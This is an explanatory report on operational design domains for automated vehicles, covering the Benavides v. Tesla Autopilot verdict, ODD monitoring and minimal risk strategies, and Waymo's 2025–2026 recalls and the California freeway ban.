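In 2016 a driver died in a Tesla that was using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system. After the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, recommended that makers of Level 2 systems restrict them to the conditions for which they were designed. It also asked for better ways to detect whether the driver was paying attention. The board sent its recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla. Tesla did not respond, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

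The case concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S on a two-lane country road when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee told police he had looked down and missed the stop sign.

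According to the manual, Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, was only for highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software let McGee use it on this road. Autopilot capped its speed at 45 mph on roads like this one, but McGee had overridden the cap by pressing the accelerator, and the car kept steering. Because the cap depended on the kind of road, Tesla could presumably have used the same information to keep Autosteer off. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to the roads for which it was designed.

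Tesla replied, in line with SAE's guidance, that at Level 2 the driver decides when and where to use a feature. McGee accepted that watching the road was his job. In three months, the car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and he had often regained access by pulling over, shifting into Park and driving on. Tesla's critics conclude from this history that the company knew about his misuse and did little to stop it, while its supporters conclude that he was a reckless driver who ignored repeated warnings, and both readings seem fair.

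It is also uncertain whether a software limit would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. But they argued that Autopilot had made him complacent and that he would probably have paid more attention without it. Judge Beth Bloom had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably agree with the plaintiffs, and she found this evidence strong enough. She dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025) but allowed the design defect claim.

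In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled a separate claim by the plaintiffs. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the two main design-defect theories were that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to its ODD and that its checks on attention were weak, and the verdict suggests that the jury accepted them. The verdict does not show how much the missing restriction would have mattered on its own.

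Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports Tesla in the appeal. On the ODD, its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) mainly argues that Florida law judges a 2019 car by the standards of 2019, when software restrictions on where a system operates were not customary and ordinary buyers did not expect them. It adds that large awards will discourage companies from adding safety features. Super Cruise shows that such a restriction was feasible by then, though one carmaker's practice does not make it customary. Protection from liability can also discourage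 safety features, because a company that can rely on a sentence in the manual has less reason to pay for a restriction in the software.

### Does a narrow domain shift blame to the user?

The objection to ODDs is that a manufacturer can write a narrow one, hand over whenever driving becomes difficult, and blame the user for whatever happens next. In the invented example of the motorway feature, roadworks, rain and fog affected up to 110 of the commuter's trips a year, 70 of them because of roadworks. If each of those trips involved one handover request, and 10,000 such commuters missed one request in 50, cars would stop in a live motorway lane up to about 60 times a day. The manufacturer's figures for driving inside the ODD could still look excellent.

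Manufacturers can reply that they chose the limits, certified them and must answer for them. This is a good reply at Level 4, where there is no user to blame. If a robotaxi stops on a level crossing because it has begun to rain, its operator is still responsible. The reply is also persuasive under the UK scheme, because a narrow authorisation shrinks the manufacturer's market without reducing its responsibility inside the limits.

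At Level 3 the reply is only partly convincing. The manufacturer also chose how often the car hands over and how much warning it gives, so it should also answer for the handovers that its limits create. In the example, extending the ODD to roadworks would remove 70 of the 110 handovers, provided the car could drive through roadworks safely. A regulator who looked only at crashes inside the ODD would give the manufacturer no credit for this, and might penalise it, because its figures would now include the harder driving in roadworks. The regulator should also count crashes in the minute or so after each handover, and requests to take over that the driver doesn't answer.

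The objection is strongest at Level 2, where the driver is responsible throughout and the manufacturer may have done no more than state the limit. *Benavides* shows that a jury can still hold the manufacturer partly responsible, but the victims there were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that this kind of victim was new among the Autopilot cases. In most US states, a driver who sued Tesla and was assigned the same share of the blame would have recovered nothing, because that share was larger than Tesla's. A manufacturer could therefore win most cases brought by its own customers even if its software did not enforce the limit in its manual.

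## Keeping the vehicle inside its domain

An ADS has to stay within its limits without relying on a driver to obey a manual, and its safety case fails if it does not. Gyllenhammar and colleagues made staying within the ODD a separate goal in their 2025 safety argument, because the models behind the car's decisions need to be valid only inside the ODD. Outside it, the car may choose its speed from figures that nobody has checked for that road.

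In Krook and colleagues' pedestrian example, the requirement for impacts above 40 km/h was far looser on the highway than on the urban road because pedestrians were so rare on the highway. A car that left the highway and entered a town with its highway settings still on could hit people above that speed a thousand times too often, even with no fault in its software.

A developer can anticipate some exits from the ODD before launch. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), a report for the UK's Department for Transport, recommends describing the deployment, including its specific location, alongside the ODD, because real conditions may differ from what the designers intended. Where the deployment extends beyond the ODD, the vehicle will eventually reach the ODD's limit, and the developer needs a plan for what happens then.

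### Four strategies

In 2020 Gyllenhammar and colleagues proposed four generic strategies for preventing ODD exits, which Warg summarises in the ESPLANADE report. Each suits a different kind of condition. Applied to the invented motorway feature, they might look like this:

| Strategy | Conditions it suits | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Build the limit into the feature | Those the ADS controls | Top speed of 100 km/h | The car misreads its own speed |
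| II. Check before accepting the trip | Those that hold, or change predictably, until arrival | Enough daylight for the whole trip | A traffic jam delays the car until sunset |
| III. Define the limit statically | Those fixed to a place | Named motorways with a central barrier | The map is out of date |
| IV. Measure while driving | Those that can change at any moment | Rain, fog and unplanned roadworks | A sensor reports the change late or not at all |

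Warg's example of the first strategy is a top speed of 60 km/h. This limit needs no trigger on the road because the software never commands a higher speed. The fourth strategy is the most demanding because it relies on sensors to detect conditions such as floodwater and roadworks, both of which Waymo vehicles have driven into, so it makes sense to use the other three wherever they fit. They can also support the fourth. A feature that won't start on foggy mornings may still encounter fog, but it will depend on its fog sensor less often.

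Commercial features combine the strategies. *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs* (Shakeri, 2024) lists conditions from a 2023 Mercedes-Benz document on Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature. The driver could switch it on only on an autobahn, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels. Heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog, roadworks and adverse traffic conditions triggered a request for the driver to take over. A map can show where the tunnels are and how many lanes the road has. Lane markings and heavy traffic are harder to verify because either can disappear a kilometre after the driver switches the feature on, so the feature has to keep checking for them.

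### Responding before the limit

In Warg's lorry example, the ADS has to confirm throughout the trip that the lorry is within its ODD and that it will remain there. Confirming that it will remain there requires a prediction.

Before departure, the motorway feature compares the route with its map, the forecast and the time of sunset, and rejects a trip it could not finish. During the trip, it keeps comparing measured conditions with the limits and projects those conditions along the road ahead. If it predicts that the car will leave its ODD, the least disruptive response is usually to reroute, which works for planned roadworks but rarely for fog. Slowing down helps where the limit depends on speed. In rain of 1.2 mm/h, for example, the feature can stay inside its ODD by dropping from 100 to 80 km/h, but above 2.5 mm/h it cannot stay inside at any speed. The car then has to hand over to the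 commuter, or stop if the commuter does not respond. The ADS keeps driving until the commuter has taken over or the car has stopped.

Slowing down takes time, during which the car may be unsafe. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a car following another at a safe distance when rain begins. The rain immediately worsens its braking, so the same distance may no longer be safe.

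Suppose an automated car is following another car, both at 100 km/h. The car in front may brake at up to 8 m/s², and the automated car needs half a second to react. If the automated car can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road, it needs a gap of about 30 metres. If it is keeping that gap when rain reduces its braking to 4 m/s², it now needs about 62 metres, more than twice as much. By slowing at a gentle 1 m/s², it would reach a safe combination of speed and gap in a little under four seconds. If the driver in front brakes hard during that time, the cars may collide even though the monitor detected the rain immediately.

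The Fraunhofer researchers derived two thresholds for this situation: the minimum braking capacity the car must still have and the maximum time it may take to become safe again. The car can use them to decide whether to continue or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. A developer can reduce the problem by having the car increase its following distance before rain starts, based on the forecast or the look of the sky.

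### How much road a handover needs

At 100 km/h, a ten-second handover uses up 278 metres of road, all of which must lie inside the ODD. A faster car needs more, and so does any car that has to stop because nobody responds:

| Speed | Ten-second handover | Stop at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

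A map can give that much notice of a planned closure, but a camera that recognises cones at 150 metres cannot at any of these speeds.

The distances also hold only if the limit stays where it is. Suppose a band of heavy rain is moving towards the car at 40 km/h. In the 17 seconds it takes for a request to go unanswered and the car to stop, the car covers 374 metres and the rain about 190, so the car has to predict that they will meet while the rain is still more than 560 metres away. The rain will still reach the car after it has stopped.

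For a condition that worsens gradually, the developer can set the trigger below the limit. If the average rain rate can rise by 0.05 mm/h every second, it can rise by 0.85 mm/h in the 17 seconds between a handover request and a stop. The feature should then request a handover at 1.65 mm/h to be sure of stopping by the time the rate reaches the 2.5 mm/h limit. This makes the usable ODD smaller than the written one. It also causes handovers when the rain would have levelled off at 2 mm/h, but without the margin the feature could still be driving when the rain exceeds the limit.

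### How many exits the monitor may miss

Suppose the conditions around the car pass outside its ODD once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such exit in 1,000. The car then makes one undetected exit every million hours:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

If the developer wants fewer than one fatal accident from this cause per 100 million hours, fewer than 1 in 100 undetected exits from the domain must end in a fatal accident. That may be achievable if most of these exits are caused by brief showers slightly over the rain limit. It is much less likely if most of them happen when the vehicle leaves a motorway and enters a town.

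Exits that the monitor catches also add to the risk. They occur about once every 1,000 hours, so if 1 in 100,000 of the resulting handovers and stops were fatal, they alone would cause one fatal accident per 100 million hours.

An average miss rate can be misleading, because the conditions that make an exit dangerous may also prevent the monitor from detecting it. Suppose 5 per cent of exits are into dense fog, and the monitor misses 1 in 50 of those and none of the others. The average is still 1 in 1,000, but every undetected exit is into dense fog. If 1 in 10 of them is fatal, the rate is ten times the target.

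Proving the miss rate also takes a lot of data. To claim fewer than one miss in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs about 3,000 exits without a miss. At one exit per 1,000 hours, that would take three million hours of ordinary driving. Developers will have to stage most of the exits on test tracks or replay them from recordings, and then show that these resemble real ones. A forecast check that prevents half of the exits also halves the number that go undetected, provided that the monitor misses the same share of those that remain.

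Gyllenhammar and colleagues accept that the triggers will sometimes fail and leave the car outside its ODD, which it must then detect quickly and respond to. They expect some risk to remain permanently, though it should shrink as evidence from testing and operation accumulates. The UN's working group has discussed guidance for the same situation. A proposal summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions", which seems a fairer description when, for example, sudden heavy rain puts a car outside its ODD.

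### Inputs unlike the training data

An ODD monitor compares listed conditions with their limits, whereas out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. The two checks can disagree:

| | Input resembles the training data | Input does not resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | Ordinary motorway traffic in daylight | A mattress on a dry motorway |
| **Outside the ODD** | A clear night, if the training data included nights but the safety case does not | A snow-covered road, if the developer never recorded one |

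The main reason to check for unusual images is that this might detect hazards such as a mattress on the road, which rules about road type or rain will miss. The image check cannot replace those rules, because images from a clear night may resemble the component's training data even though the developer has not shown that the whole car is safe in those conditions.

In a common design, the neural network reduces each camera image to a list of numbers, and the detector raises an alarm if that list is more than a chosen distance from those of the training images. But if the network has never learned to tell a grey mattress from grey asphalt, both may produce similar numbers, and the detector will treat the mattress as road. Black ice can cause the same failure because it may look like an ordinary wet surface to a camera.

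A detector can also raise false alarms by flagging things that are unfamiliar but harmless, such as a lorry with a strange advertisement on its side. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one image in 10,000 would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour, far too many for a car that stops at each one. The developer could require five unusual images in a row, which would remove many of the false alarms but delay detection by half a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres.

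Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024) explain why it is difficult to turn the weaknesses of a machine-learned component into ordinary ODD limits. The possible contexts may be infinite, nobody knows in advance how each affects the component, and developers may update the component to handle situations they had not foreseen. A new version might handle low sun better and wet asphalt worse, which would make the old thresholds wrong. Gyllenhammar and colleagues still list the deployment of anomaly detection, which identifies unusual inputs, among the open research gaps in their safety argument.

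### A confidence score for a parking car

In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combined ODD conditions with the uncertainty of a neural network. Their example is automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a handover area and the car drives itself to a free space. A neural network detects obstacles, and an emergency brake engages if one is too close. The safety requirement is that a moving car must not collide with a pedestrian.

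They began with a graph of what the car must be able to do and which conditions each ability depends on. Detecting an obstacle, for example, depends on the weather, the light and the angle of the sun. They then took one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traced the events that could cause it or result from it. Linking those events to measurable conditions gave them a list of ODD attributes with units and thresholds. Rain, for instance, can affect both how well the car detects the pedestrian and how well it brakes on the wet road.

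The next step was to convert this analysis into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Experts supply the first tables, and simulations or field data can refine them. On the road, the car feeds the conditions it measures into the network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the evidence about the detector under those conditions.

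In a simplified example, suppose the detector is adequate with a probability of 0.97 in rain with good light and 0.90 in rain with poor light. The car has measured rain, but the probability that the light is good is only 0.7. The score is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.949. If the developer has set a minimum of 0.95, the car should slow down or stop. A plain ODD check would have to classify the light as either good or poor, whereas the score accounts for the uncertainty.

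The network also includes the detector's uncertainty. The software estimates this by running the same image through the detector's neural network several times, with different parts switched off at random, and measuring how much the answers vary. Wide variation suggests the detector may be unreliable, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because every run may miss the same pedestrian.

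Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance implemented the method in a proof-of-concept tool, Open-DSC, which shows that software can turn a hazard analysis into a score that changes with the weather. An assessor would still need to know how often the score falls before the detector misses a person, and how often it falls for no reason.

They refined the limits by training decision trees, which learn rules from examples, on simulated drives. As printed, one of the resulting rules places a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain inside the ODD, and another places it outside. If the rules give fog in metres of visibility, as the paper's table does, another pair places thicker fog inside the ODD and clearer air outside. A learned limit can evidently be precise but make no physical sense, so an engineer should review each one before it is used in a car.

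Stronger evidence on monitoring is hard to find. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes guidance on connecting an ODD definition to real-time monitoring as still limited. For now, an assessor should ask for test results from the car's own monitor, including its misses and false alarms in each condition.

### When stopping is dangerous

If the monitor works and nobody takes over, the car still has to stop somewhere. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) lists leaving the ODD, breakdowns and an unresponsive driver among the reasons for stopping. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, also treat the stop as a way of staying inside the ODD. For example, a car whose ODD excludes roadworks can stay inside it by stopping before it reaches them.

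But a stationary car can be a hazard. In a live motorway lane, other vehicles may approach it at 100 km/h or more, and heavy rain or fog makes it harder to see. Suppose the monitor raises one false alarm every 100 hours, each ends in a stop in a live lane, and one such stop in a million is fatal. The false alarms alone then cause one fatal accident per 100 million hours, which equals the entire target used above for missed exits. Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore make the car more dangerous by causing more false alarms.

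The best place to stop depends on where the vehicle is and what has gone wrong. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop immediately. J3016 leaves much of this open. A post by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls J3016's minimal risk condition ambiguous and notes that the post's author had earlier proposed ranking such conditions in a hierarchy.

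Gyllenhammar and colleagues argued for hierarchies in 2021 because an ADS can degrade in many different ways. If a developer defined only one minimal risk condition, the car would have to be able to reach it after the worst fault, which usually means stopping in its lane. It would then do so after minor faults as well, even with a hard shoulder beside it. For the motorway feature, a hierarchy might be:

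| Order of preference | Where the car stops | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency lay-by | Steering, brakes and sensors, for several more minutes |
| 2 | Hard shoulder | Steering, brakes and a view of the lanes it has to cross |
| 3 | Its own lane, with hazard lights on | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane |

A service area would be more comfortable for the commuter, but people walk there, so the car would have to leave its ODD to reach it.

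If a lay-by is 2 kilometres away and the car can still drive at 60 km/h, it would arrive in two minutes. If it stopped in the lane instead, it might stand there for half an hour before a recovery truck came. Driving on would be the worse choice only if it were more than 15 times as dangerous per minute as standing in the lane. That might be true if the brakes were failing, so the system needs a reliable estimate of the car's condition to determine whether to continue.

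The person in the car can complicate any of these stops. In their driving simulator study *What Just Happened*, Cortez, Large and Burnett (2021) point out that someone absorbed in another activity may not expect the manoeuvre, which makes their response unpredictable. The ADS will probably block the controls during the stop, but it is unclear whether people would expect this or try to intervene. Developers should test the manoeuvre with passengers who do not know it is coming.

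### Tighter limits for a degraded vehicle

A damaged car may not have to stop. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working fully after a fault, fail-degraded if it continues with reduced performance, and fail-safe if it goes to a safe state. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) set out to define these terms consistently in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. A conventional ODD suits the fail-degraded case poorly because it describes a car without faults.

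In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a temporary, tighter ODD for an impaired vehicle. Their example is a car whose brakes weaken during a trip. The system looks for limits under which the car would still be safe, such as a lower top speed or a larger minimum distance from other vehicles. If it finds them, the car drives on within those limits. Otherwise, the car may have to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. The researchers argue that driving on within tighter limits can be safer than stopping somewhere unknown or dangerous, such as the emergency lane.

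With braking limited to 4 m/s², the earlier following-distance calculation gives a minimum gap of 62 metres at 100 km/h or 42 metres at 80 km/h, so a lower speed and a longer gap can partly substitute for each other. In dense traffic the lower speed may be better, because other drivers will keep moving into a 62-metre gap.

A temporary limit does not determine every decision, because the safe speed also depends on how far ahead the car's sensors can detect obstacles. Warg and colleagues favour continuous adaptation, which is more flexible than a replacement ODD, but a replacement ODD is easier to test because the developer can examine a few fixed sets of limits in advance.

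It may also be easier to approve. In a presentation on the idea, Mut separates what the system can do safely, which its developer determines, from the ODD, which a third party controls. In his example, the system is safe with braking forces of up to 3 kilonewtons, but the ODD covers only up to 2. A fault that lowered the safe maximum to 2.5 would reduce the margin but leave the ODD valid, while one that lowered it to 1.5 would require tighter limits. If a regulator controls the ODD, the car cannot set those limits itself while driving. The developer would need approval beforehand for each degraded version of the ODD, with its own evidence, monitor settings and places to stop.

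## Widening and narrowing the domain in service: Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs driverless taxis at Level 4 in more than ten US cities. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the company and its regulators repeatedly widened and narrowed the limits within which those cars may drive. Much of the detail comes from recall reports that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. These are primary documents, but their explanations of what went wrong are the company's own. Because Waymo owns the vehicles, it can carry out a recall by changing their software or limits.

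### A larger permit and the first freeway rides

In November 2025 Waymo began taking paying passengers onto freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, the company had already carried employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year. Customers had to select a freeway preference in the app and got a freeway route only if it was substantially faster. In the Bay Area, freeway routes could cut journey times by up to half.

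On 21 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, approved a much larger operating area for Waymo. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025), Waymo's permit had covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area made up mainly of the city of Los Angeles. The approval extended it to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. Waymo gave no timetable for serving the new areas, and it still needed another state agency's approval before it could launch in San Diego.

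The larger permit added streets, but the freeway rides also reduced the time a car has to respond. A distance that gives a car five seconds' notice of roadworks on a freeway would give it about 13 seconds at 25 mph.

### School buses: breaking a rule inside the limits

The first recall after this expansion concerned driving on ordinary streets where Waymo already offered rides. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into a Waymo that had stopped for such a bus in Atlanta and then driven around the front of it, close to children getting off.

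The cars had recognised the buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo designed the ADS to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour, it could determine that a car waiting for a bus was in the way and drive on to clear the path. The feature for giving way to priority vehicles was older and had not caused this behaviour before, so evidence from the previous release would not have revealed the fault.

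Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on 2 December to conduct a recall. It linked 12 police citations but no collisions to the fault. By 5 December the school districts knew of more incidents, with 20 illegal passes that school year in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Some of these may have had another cause or led to no citation.

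The update may not have solved the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

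The district had also asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to CBT News. Waymo could easily have enforced the limit with a map and a clock, and it would have prevented some encounters with school buses. But school buses also stop on residential streets far from any school, where the cars could have made the same mistake. To avoid every school bus, Waymo would have had to suspend much of its service for several hours each school day.

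### Flooded roads in San Antonio and San Francisco

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The ADS detected water that the car might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car away, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. As with the school buses, the car detected the hazard but made the wrong tactical decision.

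Later that day Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" of the ADS, a term that seems close to ODD. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo excluded "additional operating conditions" with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The word "additional" suggests that it already excluded some. Waymo enforced the new limits through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. In a statement printed in full in IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), it described this as limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur during intense rain.

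The new limits made a car less likely to encounter a flood but did not change how it would respond to one. Waymo called the narrower scope an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. NHTSA (2026) marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report describing a remedy.

In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests the April limits had not kept all the cars off flooded streets, although CBS News does not say when each car entered one.

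San Francisco had the opposite problem on 18 November, when heavy rain flooded some streets up to three feet deep. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects the local reports. One Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes, so other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round it. Elsewhere, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day, but stalled cars were already blocking streets.

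These cars evidently detected the water, and stopping was safer for their passengers than driving into a deep flood. But a stopped car could put other drivers at risk. An earlier suspension would have kept more cars out of the flood. It is unclear whether Waymo's limits ruled out driving in that morning's rain, or whether the company had installed its final remedy by then. The recall concerned faster roads, so it may not have covered these streets.

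Remote help was slow. One passenger waited half an hour while three specialists tried to move her car out of the way. A flood affects many cars at once, so a company with enough staff for an ordinary day may have far too few. If 100 cars each needed half an hour of one specialist's time and 20 specialists were on duty, the last car would not get moving for two and a half hours. In December 2025, hundreds of requests had overwhelmed the staff when a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights. About 1,600 Waymo vehicles stalled because they needed a human to confirm that they could proceed.

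### Roadworks and the first freeway pause

Waymo changed its freeway limits more often than its other limits. Most of the dates below come from CBS News and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Information on the November scope changes comes from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that describes a later recall filing.

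| Date | Change to freeway driving | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo opens rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix | Wider |
| After incidents in April 2026 | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it improves its response to closures | Narrower |
| May 2026 | Waymo opens rides in Miami | Wider |
| From 19 May | Waymo pauses rides in all four markets | Narrower |
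| From 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving | Wider |
| September | Waymo opens rides in Austin | Wider |
| 6 November | Waymo reduces the scope to keep cars out of closed lanes | Narrower |
| 10–11 November | Waymo adds restrictions and pauses freeway rides everywhere, and California bans its driverless cars from freeways | Narrower |

In the April incidents, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and entered active roadworks. Waymo says the ADS gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the roadworks. Better recognition would not help a car that detects the cones but drives between them to avoid something else. Waymo does not say how many of the seven cars had each problem.

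Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that week, told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs, flashing lights and police ahead. In a post quoted by SFist (2026), he wrote that the car drove among construction trucks at highway speed while police chased it. Waymo said it was pausing freeway rides while it incorporated recent technical lessons into its software.

The recall report does not make clear whether Waymo's ODD excluded freeway roadworks before the incidents. A closed lane is off limits to every driver, so a developer might see no need to exclude it explicitly. Even an explicit exclusion would have done little good, because a car that fails to recognise roadworks cannot detect that it has left its ODD.

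Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, as part of a recall of 3,871 vehicles. The software recognises roadworks better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be inside them. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that enter roadworks. The lower speed and the remote help would be useful only if some cars still entered roadworks.

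It is uncertain when Waymo returned to freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. The first trips may have carried no paying passengers.

### The incidents of November 2026

Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars again failed to recognise freeway lanes that cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles had closed, according to Tiền Phong. The DMV later singled out two incidents. On 5 November, three cars drove into roadworks on US-101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a line of police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

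The police were carrying out a "traffic break". As Hogan describes it in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake, often to give others time to clear debris or an accident ahead. Police can start a traffic break on any freeway without notice, so it will not appear on a map, and Waymo could not have excluded traffic breaks without excluding freeways altogether. The car may well have detected the patrol cars as obstacles, but it did not respond to their weaving as an instruction to stay behind.

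On 6 November Waymo reduced the scope of the ADS to make cars less likely to enter closed lanes. Three days later, according to Tiền Phong, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones, and Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November. If these dates are right, the first narrowing failed within three days. But the DMV dates an incident involving three cars to 5 November, before the change. There may have been two such incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong. If there was only one incident and it happened on 5 November, it is not evidence that the first narrowing failed.

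On 11 November the DMV modified Waymo's permit to prohibit driverless operation and testing on all California freeways, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* and CBS News. The DMV found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active roadworks. It said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. It is unclear what the earlier restriction covered.

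California can restrict Waymo only within the state, but the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, and announced them the next day. One was for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes, and its final remedy was not ready. The other was for a fault at junctions where a person directs traffic. In May a Waymo had correctly stopped for a police officer, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. The software had not kept the stop instruction active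 while the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed the update for this fault on 6 November.

### What the freeway ban removes

The freeway ban covers far more than the roadworks that prompted it. The DMV could have prohibited driverless cars only from entering active roadworks, but to obey, the cars would have had to recognise roadworks, and they lacked that ability. A car can check its map to see whether a road is a freeway, so it can obey the broader ban even if its cameras misread every cone. When a system cannot reliably detect a condition, a regulator may have to exclude every road where that condition is likely.

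If the cars obey the ban, it removes the risk that a driverless Waymo will hit a worker on a California freeway. It does not make the cars better at following a police officer's signals or avoiding closed lanes, which they must still do on city streets. Mistakes there are less dangerous because speeds are lower, but more people are on foot.

The ban may also shift some risk from freeways to city streets. Suppose a passenger's ten-mile freeway trip becomes an eight-mile trip on city streets, where the expected harm per mile is twice as high. The trip then causes 1.6 times as much expected harm. The ban would still be justified if roadworks were dangerous enough, but a regulator that counted only freeway incidents would miss the added harm on city streets.

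Before Waymo can return, it has to show the DMV that its cars detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests can measure how often a specialist has to stop the car from entering a closed lane. As with missed ODD exits, proving a rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 representative closures without a mistake. The conditions that CBS News reports do not include a pass mark of this kind.

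An assessor would also want to know how many closures the cars handled correctly before the ban, but the published accounts of the recall give only the 11 failures. The failure rate would be 1 per cent if the cars met 1,100 closed lanes in the weeks when those failures happened, and 0.01 per cent if they met 110,000.

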